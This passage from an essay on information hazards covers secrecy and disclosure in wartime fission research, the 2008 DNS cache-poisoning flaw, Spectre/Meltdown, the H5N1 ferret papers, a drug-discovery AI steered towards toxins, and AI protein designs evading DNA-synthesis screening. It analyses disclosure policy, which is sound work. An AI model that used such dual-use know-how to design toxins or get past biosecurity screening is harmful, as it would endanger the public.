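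In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make carbon very promising as a moderator for a chain reaction. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the physicist who handled the Columbia group's administration, then asked Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg and got 7.5 millibarns for carbon, give or take 1. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, so the result did not quite rule carbon out. But Bothe concluded that it was hardly usable, and the German programme went on to rely on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped to England, also overestimated carbon's absorption, but colleagues could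 check their work against Fermi's, while Bothe had nothing to check his against. Weart therefore thinks that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalysed both sides' measurements with modern data and reached a very different view of the German decision. They calculate that Bothe's graphite had an absorption cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, of which pure carbon accounts for only 3.2 and impurities, mainly boron, for the rest. On their reading, Bothe was wrong about carbon but right that the graphite available to him was impractical for a reactor.

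German scientists also learned of the boron soon afterwards. Wilhelm Hanle reported it in April 1941, and the army acknowledged it in a review of February 1942 but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. In January 1940 Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for pure graphite, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. Park and colleagues think Fermi's 3.0 was right "almost certainly by mistake", because his experiment had flaws that made graphite look better than it was, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. In January 1941, he and Szilard ran into the same puzzle about missing boron within two weeks of Bothe. They got past it because an oil company in Pennsylvania happened to produce exceptionally pure coke, and because the government gave the project the highest priority for war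 production. Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

Fermi's figure matched the 3 millibarns that Werner Heisenberg, the German programme's leading theorist, had predicted in 1939. If the Germans had seen it in 1940, they would have had good reason to suspect impurities in Bothe's sample as soon as he reported his result. That might have saved them a few months, but it would not have given them the coke. If Park and colleagues, who write about materials rather than secrecy, are right, Weart's suggestion looks much weaker.

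Historians still disagree about how to describe what Bothe did. Cameron Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, calls the measurement mistaken but the experiment well conceived and well executed. If German physicists had believed in graphite from the summer of 1940, they might have looked harder for pure coke while they still had the army's full support. Silence about graphite probably caused Germany some delay and confusion but didn't prevent it from building a bomb.

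### Flyorov's letter to Stalin

Georgy Flyorov was one of the few people well placed to notice the gap in the journals. In 1940, according to the Nuclear Museum, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to the Linda Hall Library, he looked through foreign journals, found nothing on fission from the past two years, and concluded that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb.

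In April 1942 Flyorov wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet nuclear programme. He had wanted one before he noticed that papers were missing. The New York Review of Books, summarising the work of the historian David Holloway, reports that he had already tried and failed to persuade colleagues and officials, and that the missing papers made him more determined. The silence gave him evidence that other countries took the idea seriously.

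He was not the first to write to the leadership either. In February 1941 the physicist Victor Maslov appealed for work on military uses of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*. He began by pointing to recent research, most of it published abroad. The archive's summary describes the letter as a final attempt, made despite strong criticism from leading scientists in Moscow. Open papers had therefore given a Soviet physicist the military idea more than a year before another became alarmed that such papers were missing.

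Stalin's government also had spies, and during 1941 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, received a series of reports that Britain and America were doing atomic research. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, he suspected a ploy to make the Soviet Union waste money, until material from the British spy John Cairncross, and later from a source inside the British project, began to ease his doubts. Soviet intelligence also obtained the Maud Report, in which a committee of scientists advised the British government on an atomic bomb.

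On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. The order came five months after Flyorov's letter. The first Soviet intelligence reports came before the letter, although a popular account by Scientific Russia presents the intelligence as having confirmed what Flyorov had worked out. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit those reports with changing the Kremlin's mind, because people had previously assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* also attributes the restart to intelligence, while the Wilson Center, which holds many of the translated documents, credits both the intelligence and pressure from Soviet scientists.

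Flyorov's letter was probably one of several influences. It might have carried some extra weight, though this is speculation, because he had reached his conclusion without help from spies and so could not have been fooled by the kind of plot that Beria feared. In the expression for a pointer's extra harm, *P*₀ was already high, since Stalin's government was likely to learn of the Western projects whether or not anyone noticed the missing papers.

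The restart was also small. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, knew from intelligence how far ahead the Americans were and pleaded with Beria for more support. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Stalin made the project a high-priority industrial effort only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August he set up a special committee to run it.

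After the bombing, anyone who had doubted that an atomic bomb would work knew that it did. This was a clear example of an idea hazard, because it showed that the bomb was possible without revealing its design. But the bombing also showed how much damage one bomb could do and that the United States was willing to use it, so we can't attribute the change in Stalin's priorities to proof of feasibility alone. Kurchatov hardly needed that proof, though the people who controlled his budget may have.

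### How a reader infers a secret from silence

Flyorov's inference relies on knowing how often papers on a subject usually appear. A specialist who follows the subject notices when they stop. If interest had been growing, it is unlikely that everyone lost interest at once, so somebody probably had a reason to hold the papers back. Few people would go to that trouble over something worthless, so the specialist concludes that the subject is valuable.

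The strength of the conclusion depends on how likely the silence would have been anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

odds after = odds before × *P*(silence if there is a secret project) / *P*(silence if there is none)

Suppose a physicist thinks there is a one in five chance of a secret project, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the journals would fall silent with 90% probability if there were a project and 5% probability if there were not. Silence is then 18 times as likely with a project as without one, so noticing it raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

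If war has taken most physicists away from their usual research, there might be a 50% chance that fission papers would disappear even without a bomb project. The ratio then drops to 1.8, and the physicist should put the probability of a bomb project at only 31%. Flyorov had to consider this explanation because Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941, when physicists moved to war work. But the American papers had stopped appearing in mid-1940, while the United States was still at peace. That made the explanation less likely, though still possible, since some American scientists were already moving into military research such as radar.

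The reader also needs to know how often papers on the subject normally appear. If they appear at random at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none for two years is *e*⁻², or about 14%, so such a gap means very little. At one a month, the chance is *e*⁻²⁴, or about one in 26 billion, and the reader can rule out bad luck. In a field that has always been secret, silence is equally likely whether or not anyone has made a breakthrough, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing. The silence of a weapons laboratory that has never published therefore reveals less than that of a university department or an AI company that used to publish and has stopped.

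People can also misread a sign of secrecy and still reach the right answer. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Halban in Paris to a colleague that included the words "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard took this to mean that Joliot was working on fission, which was one reason he wrote to Joliot. Joliot was about to start, but Weart found that he had not begun when the colleague left Paris, and nobody knows which experiments Halban meant. Beria suspected the opposite risk, that a rival might stage a secret to mislead.

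Even a correct inference from missing papers reveals only that a secret exists. Flyorov could infer that the Americans had a project, but not that carbon would work as a moderator or that reactors produce plutonium. The Soviet Union needed its own physicists and its spies to get any further. The German army decided that its uranium work would not affect the war soon enough, and handed it to the education ministry in early 1942. American papers had been missing for about a year and a half by then, but the army had not sped up the work in response.

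### When suppression attracts attention

Breit's committee worked quietly. Censorship that the public can see also risks drawing attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may invest more in exploring it, and that censoring a book often brings it more readers. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

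Famous cases like this one are a biased sample, because nobody remembers the books that censors successfully suppressed. China's sudden block of the photo-sharing service Instagram allows a better test. The government blocked it on the mainland on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. Anyone who still posted from the mainland needed software such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. Many Instagram posts carry a location, so researchers can count the people who kept posting.

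In a large sample of such posts, the number of mainland users fell from an average of 6,368 a day to 3,376. Instagram therefore lost almost half its active mainland users because of the block. The other half got around the censors, many evidently for the first time. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

People who had installed a VPN to look at photographs could now open everything else the government blocked. New Twitter accounts located in mainland China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose sharply, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Interest in the Hong Kong protests can't easily explain the Twitter jump, because it came with the block rather than the start of the protests, and Hong Kong saw no similar rise. However, Twitter users who share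 their location may not be typical, and the Wikipedia counts include readers outside China.

The result supports only part of Bostrom's warning. These people came to forbidden material out of habit rather than because it was secret. Most of the accounts the new Twitter users followed first belonged to entertainers and athletes. The effect should also be strongest when a block is sudden, people have no substitute for what they lost, and the authorities rarely punish evasion. The Chinese government blocked Google more slowly, making it unreliable for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which gave users time to drift away. Breit's committee could not have phased out fission papers in the same way, because any paper it let through to make publication look normal might have contained a result like Turner's.

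## The 2008 DNS flaw: announcing that a weakness exists and withholding the details

Breit's committee could try to hide that there was anything to find, but this is rarely possible with a flaw in widely used software, because someone has to persuade thousands of strangers to install the fix. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky tried a compromise. He announced a serious flaw in the internet's Domain Name System and asked people not to discuss publicly what it was for about a month, but the secret got out after 13 days.

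The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names, such as google.com, into the numerical addresses computers use. Most computers rely on a shared server that stores the answers it receives, so an attacker who gets it to store a false address can send its users to a fake bank or intercept their email. Kaminsky had found a way to make this kind of attack work in seconds. The attack itself was already known, as the coordination centre CERT/CC acknowledged in its advisory, *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008).

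### From private warning to public attack

Kaminsky found the flaw in early 2008 and told Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software. On 31 March, sixteen people from Microsoft, Cisco and the main DNS software projects met in secret at Microsoft's headquarters. *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* (Davis, 2008) reports that one programmer flew in from Amsterdam without knowing why. CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors, beginning with a survey that gave no details. Telling the people who can fix a problem before telling the public is called coordinated disclosure.

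On 8 July, the vendors released their patches together and Kaminsky announced the flaw. He planned to explain it at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. In a 9 July post, *An Astonishing Collaboration* (reproduced by CircleID), he asked researchers to keep speculation off public forums until his talk. Anyone who worked out the flaw and told him privately could join him on stage at another conference.

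Pieter de Boer found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement, according to Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, but the public didn't learn of this until August. On 21 July the German researcher Halvar Flake published a guess that was very nearly right. The firm Matasano Security then posted a full explanation and soon withdrew it, but copies had already spread.

Working attack code appeared on 23 July, according to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an organisation for people who run DNS servers. By 30 July there was a confirmed attack on an AT&T server in Texas. The people affected included the author of the first published attack code. Customers who tried to reach Google got a copy of its home page that secretly clicked on advertisements.

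### What the patch and the announcement gave away

A patch often reveals the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old software with the new and see what changed. To avoid this, Kaminsky's group chose a repair that made many kinds of forged answers less likely to succeed, rather than one that corrected a particular mistake. It cut the chance of a forger guessing correctly from 1 in 65,536 to at most 1 in 163,840,000. The programmer Daniel Bernstein had recommended the same defence years earlier, so adopting it didn't show which new trick had made it urgent. Securosis (2008), a security firm that interviewed Kaminsky for the launch, said that nobody could directly reverse-engineer the flaw from the fix.

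The announcement also revealed that nearly every maker of DNS software had the same flaw, so it had to lie in the shared design rather than in one company's code. Readers knew too that the flaw was new and severe, and that Bernstein's defence worked against it. Kaminsky's post named earlier researchers whose findings the patch also addressed, and invited readers to build on the same bugs he had built on. In Bostrom's terms this was mainly an idea hazard, since the technique was new. But Kaminsky was also drawing attention to old, published weaknesses that many servers still had.

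Those clues were enough for Flake. In *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008), he wrote that he had done almost no work on network protocols and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text. He was a professional reverse engineer, so his success doesn't show that a novice could have done it. Another researcher, Alexander Sotirov (2008), objected to calling Matasano's post a leak, arguing that Flake already had 95% of the answer and any specialist would soon have corrected the rest. Kaminsky conceded in *Black Ops 2008*, a later version of his talk, that the idea of a bug nobody can reverse-engineer was "officially discredited".

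### Whether asking for silence helped

The request for silence irritated some of the people it was meant to restrain. Three days before the guess, Richard Bejtlich (2008), a security specialist, wrote on a mailing list that such requests "invite the very attention they seek to avoid". Flake said he was guessing because he disagreed with the request. De Boer, who had the answer much sooner, published nothing. The request may therefore have restrained de Boer and provoked Flake, but nobody knows how many people it influenced.

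Flake objected that silence would hide how hard the puzzle was. Suppose an ordinary security worker would need four days to solve it and a clever criminal would need one day. The criminal would then have the answer after a day, while the people running DNS servers believed they had thirty. Public guessing would at least give the server operators a more realistic deadline.

De Boer's 51 hours suggest that Flake was right about the difficulty. But Flake didn't account for attackers who would never have solved the puzzle themselves and would be helped by a public answer. Vixie had warned of this in mid-July in *Not a Guessing Game*, also on CircleID, telling would-be guessers that a correct guess would let them "control the schedule".

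*Responsible Disclosure* (2008), by Sid Faber of CERT, offers a little evidence about what such attackers were doing. It traced how the news travelled through underground chat channels. Someone posted the original announcement in a channel where people were discussing marijuana, and the reaction was "haha nice". After 21 July, links to the details circulated in several channels within about a day. This fits the idea that many attackers wait for someone else to do the work, though a capable attacker would have had no reason to discuss progress in those channels.

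Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to a week after the attack code came out. This is weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw during the 13 days of secrecy, because, as Davis points out, a skilled attacker would have left little trace.

Secrecy also caused problems for the defenders. Administrators had to decide whether to change an essential system without knowing what they were protecting it from. The patch didn't work properly with some corporate firewalls, and Nominum, whose software served 150 million broadband customers, had to prepare its version without the usual outside testing. After the release, an outsider named Tom Cross pointed out that many devices between a DNS server and the internet undid the patch by replacing its random numbers with predictable ones. Faber later estimated that this problem affected 5–10% of systems. More reviewers might have caught it before July,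 but any of them could have leaked the secret.

Withholding details also made people doubt that the flaw was real. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) quotes the public suspicion of one doubter, Thomas Ptacek of Matasano, that the announcement had no "meat" to it. To overcome this scepticism, Kaminsky explained the flaw in confidence to Ptacek and two other experts on 9 July, and they came away convinced. Ptacek then prepared a description to publish alongside the August talk. Matasano posted it before the talk, by accident according to Ptacek, and so revealed the full details.

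### How many systems were patched in time

The patch changed how a server sends its queries, so outsiders could see which servers had it. *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl and Kaplan, 2008) tracked its spread in Austria using the logs of a server that handles addresses ending in .at. Before the announcement, about 15% of the Austrian DNS servers observed already seemed to have the defence. By 21 July, the day of Flake's guess, another 15% of the busy servers had installed the patch and 66% were still unprotected.

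Large internet providers had done better than small operators at protecting their servers. Servers patched since the announcement sent 28% of DNS queries, and unprotected servers sent 50%. These shares are a better guide to how many people were at risk than a count of servers, since a provider's server may have many users.

Faber's measurements, which used different data, were more encouraging. Among home users' connections, the vulnerable share fell from 70% to 47% after the first weekend and then barely moved for a week. Among the organisations' servers he tracked, it started at 62% and fell by about ten points in the first week and about eight points a week after that, which implies roughly 45% when the guess appeared. Among visitors to Kaminsky's test page, the unprotected share started at 86%, and after the leak he told reporters it was still more than half, according to VentureBeat.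 Visitors to a test page are not a random sample, but all these measurements suggest that about half of the DNS service people relied on was still exposed when the secret came out.

News of the leak doesn't seem to have made administrators hurry. Kaminsky told everyone to patch immediately, even if it meant staying late. Yet in Lendl's follow-up report (2008), the unprotected share of busy Austrian servers had fallen only from 66% to 62% by 27 July. Lendl counted a server as patched only after more than one day of good results, so he may have missed some late repairs. Patching of Faber's servers also continued at about the same pace as before the leak.

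If the secret had lasted the remaining 16 days, operators patching at that pace would have protected about 18 more servers in every hundred before the details came out. A much longer silence would have achieved little, because patching levelled off after about a month with roughly a quarter of the servers Faber studied still vulnerable. In November, *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds* (Prince, 2008) reported a similar share from a separate survey. Faber concluded that the planned 30 days were enough and that the early disclosure led to attacks before patching was complete.

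Without an announcement, hardly anyone would have rushed to install an unexplained patch, and many servers would have stayed vulnerable. The publicity also strengthened the case for DNSSEC, a more thorough repair that lets computers check the origin of a DNS answer. Engineers had promoted it for years with little success. The top level of the DNS adopted it in July 2010, and Vixie told eSecurity Planet for *The Black Hat Kaminsky DNS Flaw* that this would not have happened without Kaminsky's discovery.

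### Spectre and Meltdown: when the repair is the clue

Kaminsky's group could keep its patch secret until it was ready, but the companies dealing with Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors, couldn't, because developers of the Linux operating system work in public. Researchers had told Intel and other manufacturers about the flaws in mid-2017, and the companies agreed to say nothing until 9 January 2018.

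In late 2017 Linux developers rushed through a large change to how the system separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down, which developers normally try hard to avoid, and they offered little explanation. On 26 December an engineer at AMD, Intel's main rival, wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's processors were not vulnerable to the attacks the change was meant to stop. Outsiders worked out much of the flaw, the press reported an Intel design flaw on 2 January, and the companies disclosed everything the next day, six days earlier than planned.

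Readers of the Linux mailing lists had noticed a departure from routine, as Flyorov had with the missing papers. Developers would normally have resisted a change that slowed the system so much. The readers learned more than Flyorov did, because they could see from the change which part of the system needed protection.

### How often two people find the same flaw

None of this shows that an announcement did harm unless outsiders would have taken longer to find the flaw without it. In the search model, *P*₀ is the chance of discovery without a pointer. Two groups estimated this chance for software flaws in 2017 and got very different answers.

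*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examines a private collection of more than 200 flaws that the software's makers had not known about and that someone had written code to attack. It estimates that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examines duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Android and the Chrome and Firefox browsers. It estimates that between 15% and 20% of flaws have at least two independent discoverers within a year.

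The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues used flaws that had been reported so developers could fix them, in popular programs that many researchers were searching at once. Ablon and Bogart used flaws chosen for attacks, whose owners had an interest in keeping ones that others would struggle to find. The RAND figure doesn't include second discoverers who also kept quiet, so the true rate for that collection could be higher. The RAND data are probably the closer match for a secret held by a government or a criminal group, while the higher estimate seems more appropriate for a flaw in a browser that hundreds of people are testing.

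Either rate makes the DNS case look unusual. If discoveries arrive steadily through the year, a 5.7% annual chance is about 0.2% over 13 days, and a 20% chance is about 0.8%. At least two outsiders found Kaminsky's flaw in that time, in a system that dated from 1983. The rates are averages over very different software, but even if this flaw were ten times easier to find than the higher rate implies, one discovery in those 13 days would have been unlikely, so the announcement almost certainly sped up the search.

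The announcement may not have brought the discovery forward by many years, though. Bert Hubert, who wrote another DNS program, was already drafting a standard on resisting forged answers when Kaminsky found the flaw, and Kaminsky thought the draft's reasoning implied such a bug must exist. Meltdown is a stronger reason not to rely on averages, because three teams discovered it independently without a public announcement to guide them.

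Both estimates also predate AI models that can search code for flaws. If many people run similar models on the same programs, duplicate discoveries should become more common, and keeping quiet about a flaw would then give defenders less time to fix it. The same models could also shorten the time between a patch and a working attack. In 2008 that took 15 days, and the details were public for only the last two. Half the servers still weren't ready when the attack appeared.

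## Scientists who published a warning: bird flu, AI-designed toxins and mirror bacteria

Kaminsky had a patch ready before he told the public about the DNS flaw. Biologists who discover a danger rarely have a comparable fix, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software update. Lewis and colleagues suggest three principles for deciding what to publish. Researchers should anticipate, before starting the work, whether it could produce hazardous information. They should consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage compared with good ones.

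Between 2011 and 2025, four groups of scientists publicized a biological or chemical danger, and only one of them had something like a fix for it.

### Bird flu: arguing about details after the announcement

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It hasn't caused a pandemic because it doesn't spread easily from person to person. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had modified the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid" and described the result as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo,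 had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment.

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both, so the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review them. The main result was already in the news, so the board could only debate how much detail to release. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over the journals, so it couldn't enforce its recommendations.

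In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members explained why in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wrote that before these experiments nobody had been sure H5N1 could ever become able to spread between mammals, and that governments could now prepare for such a virus emerging naturally. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard in order to warn people, and tried to contain the data hazard.

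Redacting details only works if those details are what an attacker lacks. In February 2012 the World Health Organization invited 22 people to Geneva, including some directly involved in the research, to read the full and redacted papers. Some of them observed that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Laboratories that monitor bird flu also had good reason to want the list of mutations, but nobody had a way to send it to all of them and keep it confidential. The participants agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers.

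Withholding some of the details also made the danger harder to judge. Two weeks after the Geneva meeting, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) complained that it could not assess the risk properly without the data, and that it was unclear how badly the new viruses affected animals. ECDC's *Laboratory created A H5N1 viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012) supported open publication.

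At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The majority had concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. If they were right, Fouchier had made his virus sound more dangerous than it was, and the public had his description for about nine months before *Science* published the data that could correct it. American officials had made a similar mistake in the 1990s when they exaggerated how easy biological weapons were to produce.

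The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted that it would help defenders much in the near term, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. They warned that too much attention to the laboratory mutations might distract from natural ones that mattered more. The search model leaves out this harm, since a pointer can send defenders to the wrong place.

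The board may have reversed its position for practical reasons, rather than because it had come to think redaction unnecessary. According to Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, redaction failed because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". American policy was also an obstacle. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) explain in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that a 1985 presidential directive left no option between open and classified research. Classification was impractical for work that two university laboratories had already done in the open.

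The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, according to a timeline from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council. No attack based on either paper is publicly known. The dispute changed how scientists and governments handled such research. Thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in their experiments, which eventually lasted a year. In 2013 the US health department began requiring a special review before it would fund such experiments. Epstein notes that the government's wider funding pause of October 2014 was a response to accidents at federal laboratories, so it shouldn't be attributed to the H5N1 publicity.

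Lewis and colleagues use the case to argue against late attempts at secrecy. A public dispute over whether to publish shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most and rewards scientists who want notoriety. The researchers and their funder could have discussed publication before the first ferret caught the virus, when they could still have kept the work quiet. But it is much less clear that silence would have been right. Lewis and colleagues count nature among the bad actors, because such a virus could also evolve in poultry. Publishing the mutations helps people who want to build one, but it also makes a natural one easier to notice.

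### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

No board reviewed the next warning. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a series of conferences on how new science could be misused. For one of them, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, considered how their own software could be misused. They normally used toxicity data to steer the software away from harmful compounds, and they decided to try steering it towards them instead.

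Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new compounds that might be toxic. These were computer predictions, and the team did not make any of the substances. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a three-page comment published by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues in March 2022, described the exercise but left out the list of candidates.

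They wanted to reach others in their field. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from Lentzos's university, King's College London, calls the paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs. Fabio Urbina told Scientific American that the experience felt "a little surreal" because it was so similar to the company's ordinary work.

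The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and adds that there is already no shortage of them. The search model supports this, since a pointer saves little searching where many options already work, and Aum Shinrikyo didn't need a new compound for its 1995 attack. A model's prediction can also be wrong. Even if it is right, somebody still has to make the substance and deliver it, which takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill. So the figure of 40,000 sounds much more alarming than it is, and it is almost no guide to how many usable weapons the software had found.

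However, the objection mostly concerns how much the paper would help an attacker, whereas Urbina and colleagues were worried that companies like theirs had powerful tools and had given little thought to misuse. Their own behaviour is decent evidence for this. They already had the software, the data and the expertise, but had lacked a reason to use their model to design toxic molecules. The conference gave them one, and the computation then took a single night. This is a small example of how much pointing out a possibility can matter when people already have the means, although they wished nobody harm and only produced a list of molecules.

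It is harder to say whether they needed to run the model at all. A hypothetical warning would have revealed less, and the guidance on biosecurity vulnerabilities mentioned earlier advises taking as few steps towards a real hazard as possible. But drug companies might have ignored a hypothetical warning, just as some security experts doubted Kaminsky until he explained the flaw to them. Urbina and colleagues themselves wrote that they had "crossed a grey moral boundary".

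*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes the work as a thought experiment that "evolved into a computational proof". The paper got plenty of attention from newspapers and magazines, and Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, prepared a talk on it for the US National Academies. There is much less evidence about whether the warning achieved its purpose of getting drug companies to change how they protect their models. Nobody has publicly connected the paper with an attempt to make a weapon.

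### Repairing DNA screening before publishing

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began investigating whether AI tools for designing proteins could get around those checks. When computer tests suggested that they could, the two scientists kept the finding quiet and approached people who could address it.

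Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a confidential two-year project. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the fix took ten months and that the team then distributed it to DNA-synthesis companies around the world. According to a summary in Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers worked with four such companies to test and improve the screening. The companies already had the update when the researchers published in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Microsoft calls this a "cybersecurity-style response", and it closely resembles the coordinated disclosure that Kaminsky attempted in 2008.

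The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent bad actors from replicating it. His solution was to endow a nonprofit organisation that sets different levels of access and decides person by person how much of the withheld material to share. It was the first time *Science* had agreed to such an arrangement.

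The Geneva meeting had judged more or less this arrangement impractical in 2012, and Lewis and colleagues had suggested it in 2018 as one option between openness and secrecy. It worked this time partly because somebody was willing to pay for it and run it. Fewer people also needed the restricted material. Monitoring laboratories in many countries each needed the list of bird flu mutations itself, whereas a DNA-synthesis company needs only the updated software, so most defenders can benefit without seeing what is restricted.

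The number of readers matters because one leak is enough. Suppose that each approved reader has a 1% chance of leaking the material, independently of the others. With *n* readers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 18% for 20 readers and 87% for 200. Tiered access therefore looks promising for details that a few specialists need to check, and much less promising for details that a whole profession needs in order to do its job.

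The arrangement has weaknesses even for a small group. A private organisation has to judge strangers' motives, and it will probably trust a professor at a famous university more readily than an equally honest but unknown researcher. Attackers can also learn from the published part of the paper that the screening had a gap, which could encourage them to look for another one or for a company that hasn't installed the update. It is too early to say whether the secret will hold, but the method is attracting imitators. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello to restrict biological AI tools according to their risk. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends tiered access to high-risk data, records of who has used it, and a review of sensitive papers before submission.

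### Mirror bacteria: a warning years in advance

The mirror-image organisms that researchers asked Claude about in the test described earlier do not exist. The idea of making them has been public for years, and people used to be optimistic about it. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that George Church and Ed Regis promoted it in their book *Regenesis*, partly because they expected that mirror life could not affect ordinary life. Some scientists also hoped to use mirror bacteria to produce mirror proteins, which break down slowly and could be good medicines.

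In December 2024 Kate Adamala and a large group of colleagues, Church among them, published a warning called *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They argued that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators might not eat them, so an escape could threaten people and much other life. They also released a long technical report on feasibility and risks. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, an account of two Japanese symposia, reports their estimate that someone could create mirror life within 10 to 30 years and their recommendation that nobody do so unless new data dispels the concerns.

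The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria went public because the people most likely to build them were well-meaning scientists who wrongly believed it was safe. Lewis and colleagues note that leaving such people uninformed makes accidents more likely. Privately warning the handful of laboratories in the field might have worked for a year or two, but it would not have reached students who will enter the field in the 2030s, or the organisations that will decide whether to fund them. There was also no recipe to withhold, because nobody yet knew how to build mirror bacteria.

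The physicists of 1939 had only weeks to agree not to publish, and any of several groups could act on what the others published. Nobody can yet act on the warning about mirror bacteria, so in the expression for a pointer's extra harm, *A*, the share of searchers who could carry out the option, is currently zero. But *A* may rise over the next few decades, and people will still remember the warning and be able to read the paper. A patient state programme could then start from its list of reasons why the organism would be hard to stop. The best reply is probably that very few governments or groups would want a weapon likely to spread to their own people and crops, though a few might be enough.

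Uncertainty about the danger makes the decision harder. Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, but here caution could justify either warning the public about the organism or staying silent to avoid spreading the information. The case for a warning seems stronger in this instance, because the idea was already in a popular book and researchers were already working on the components.

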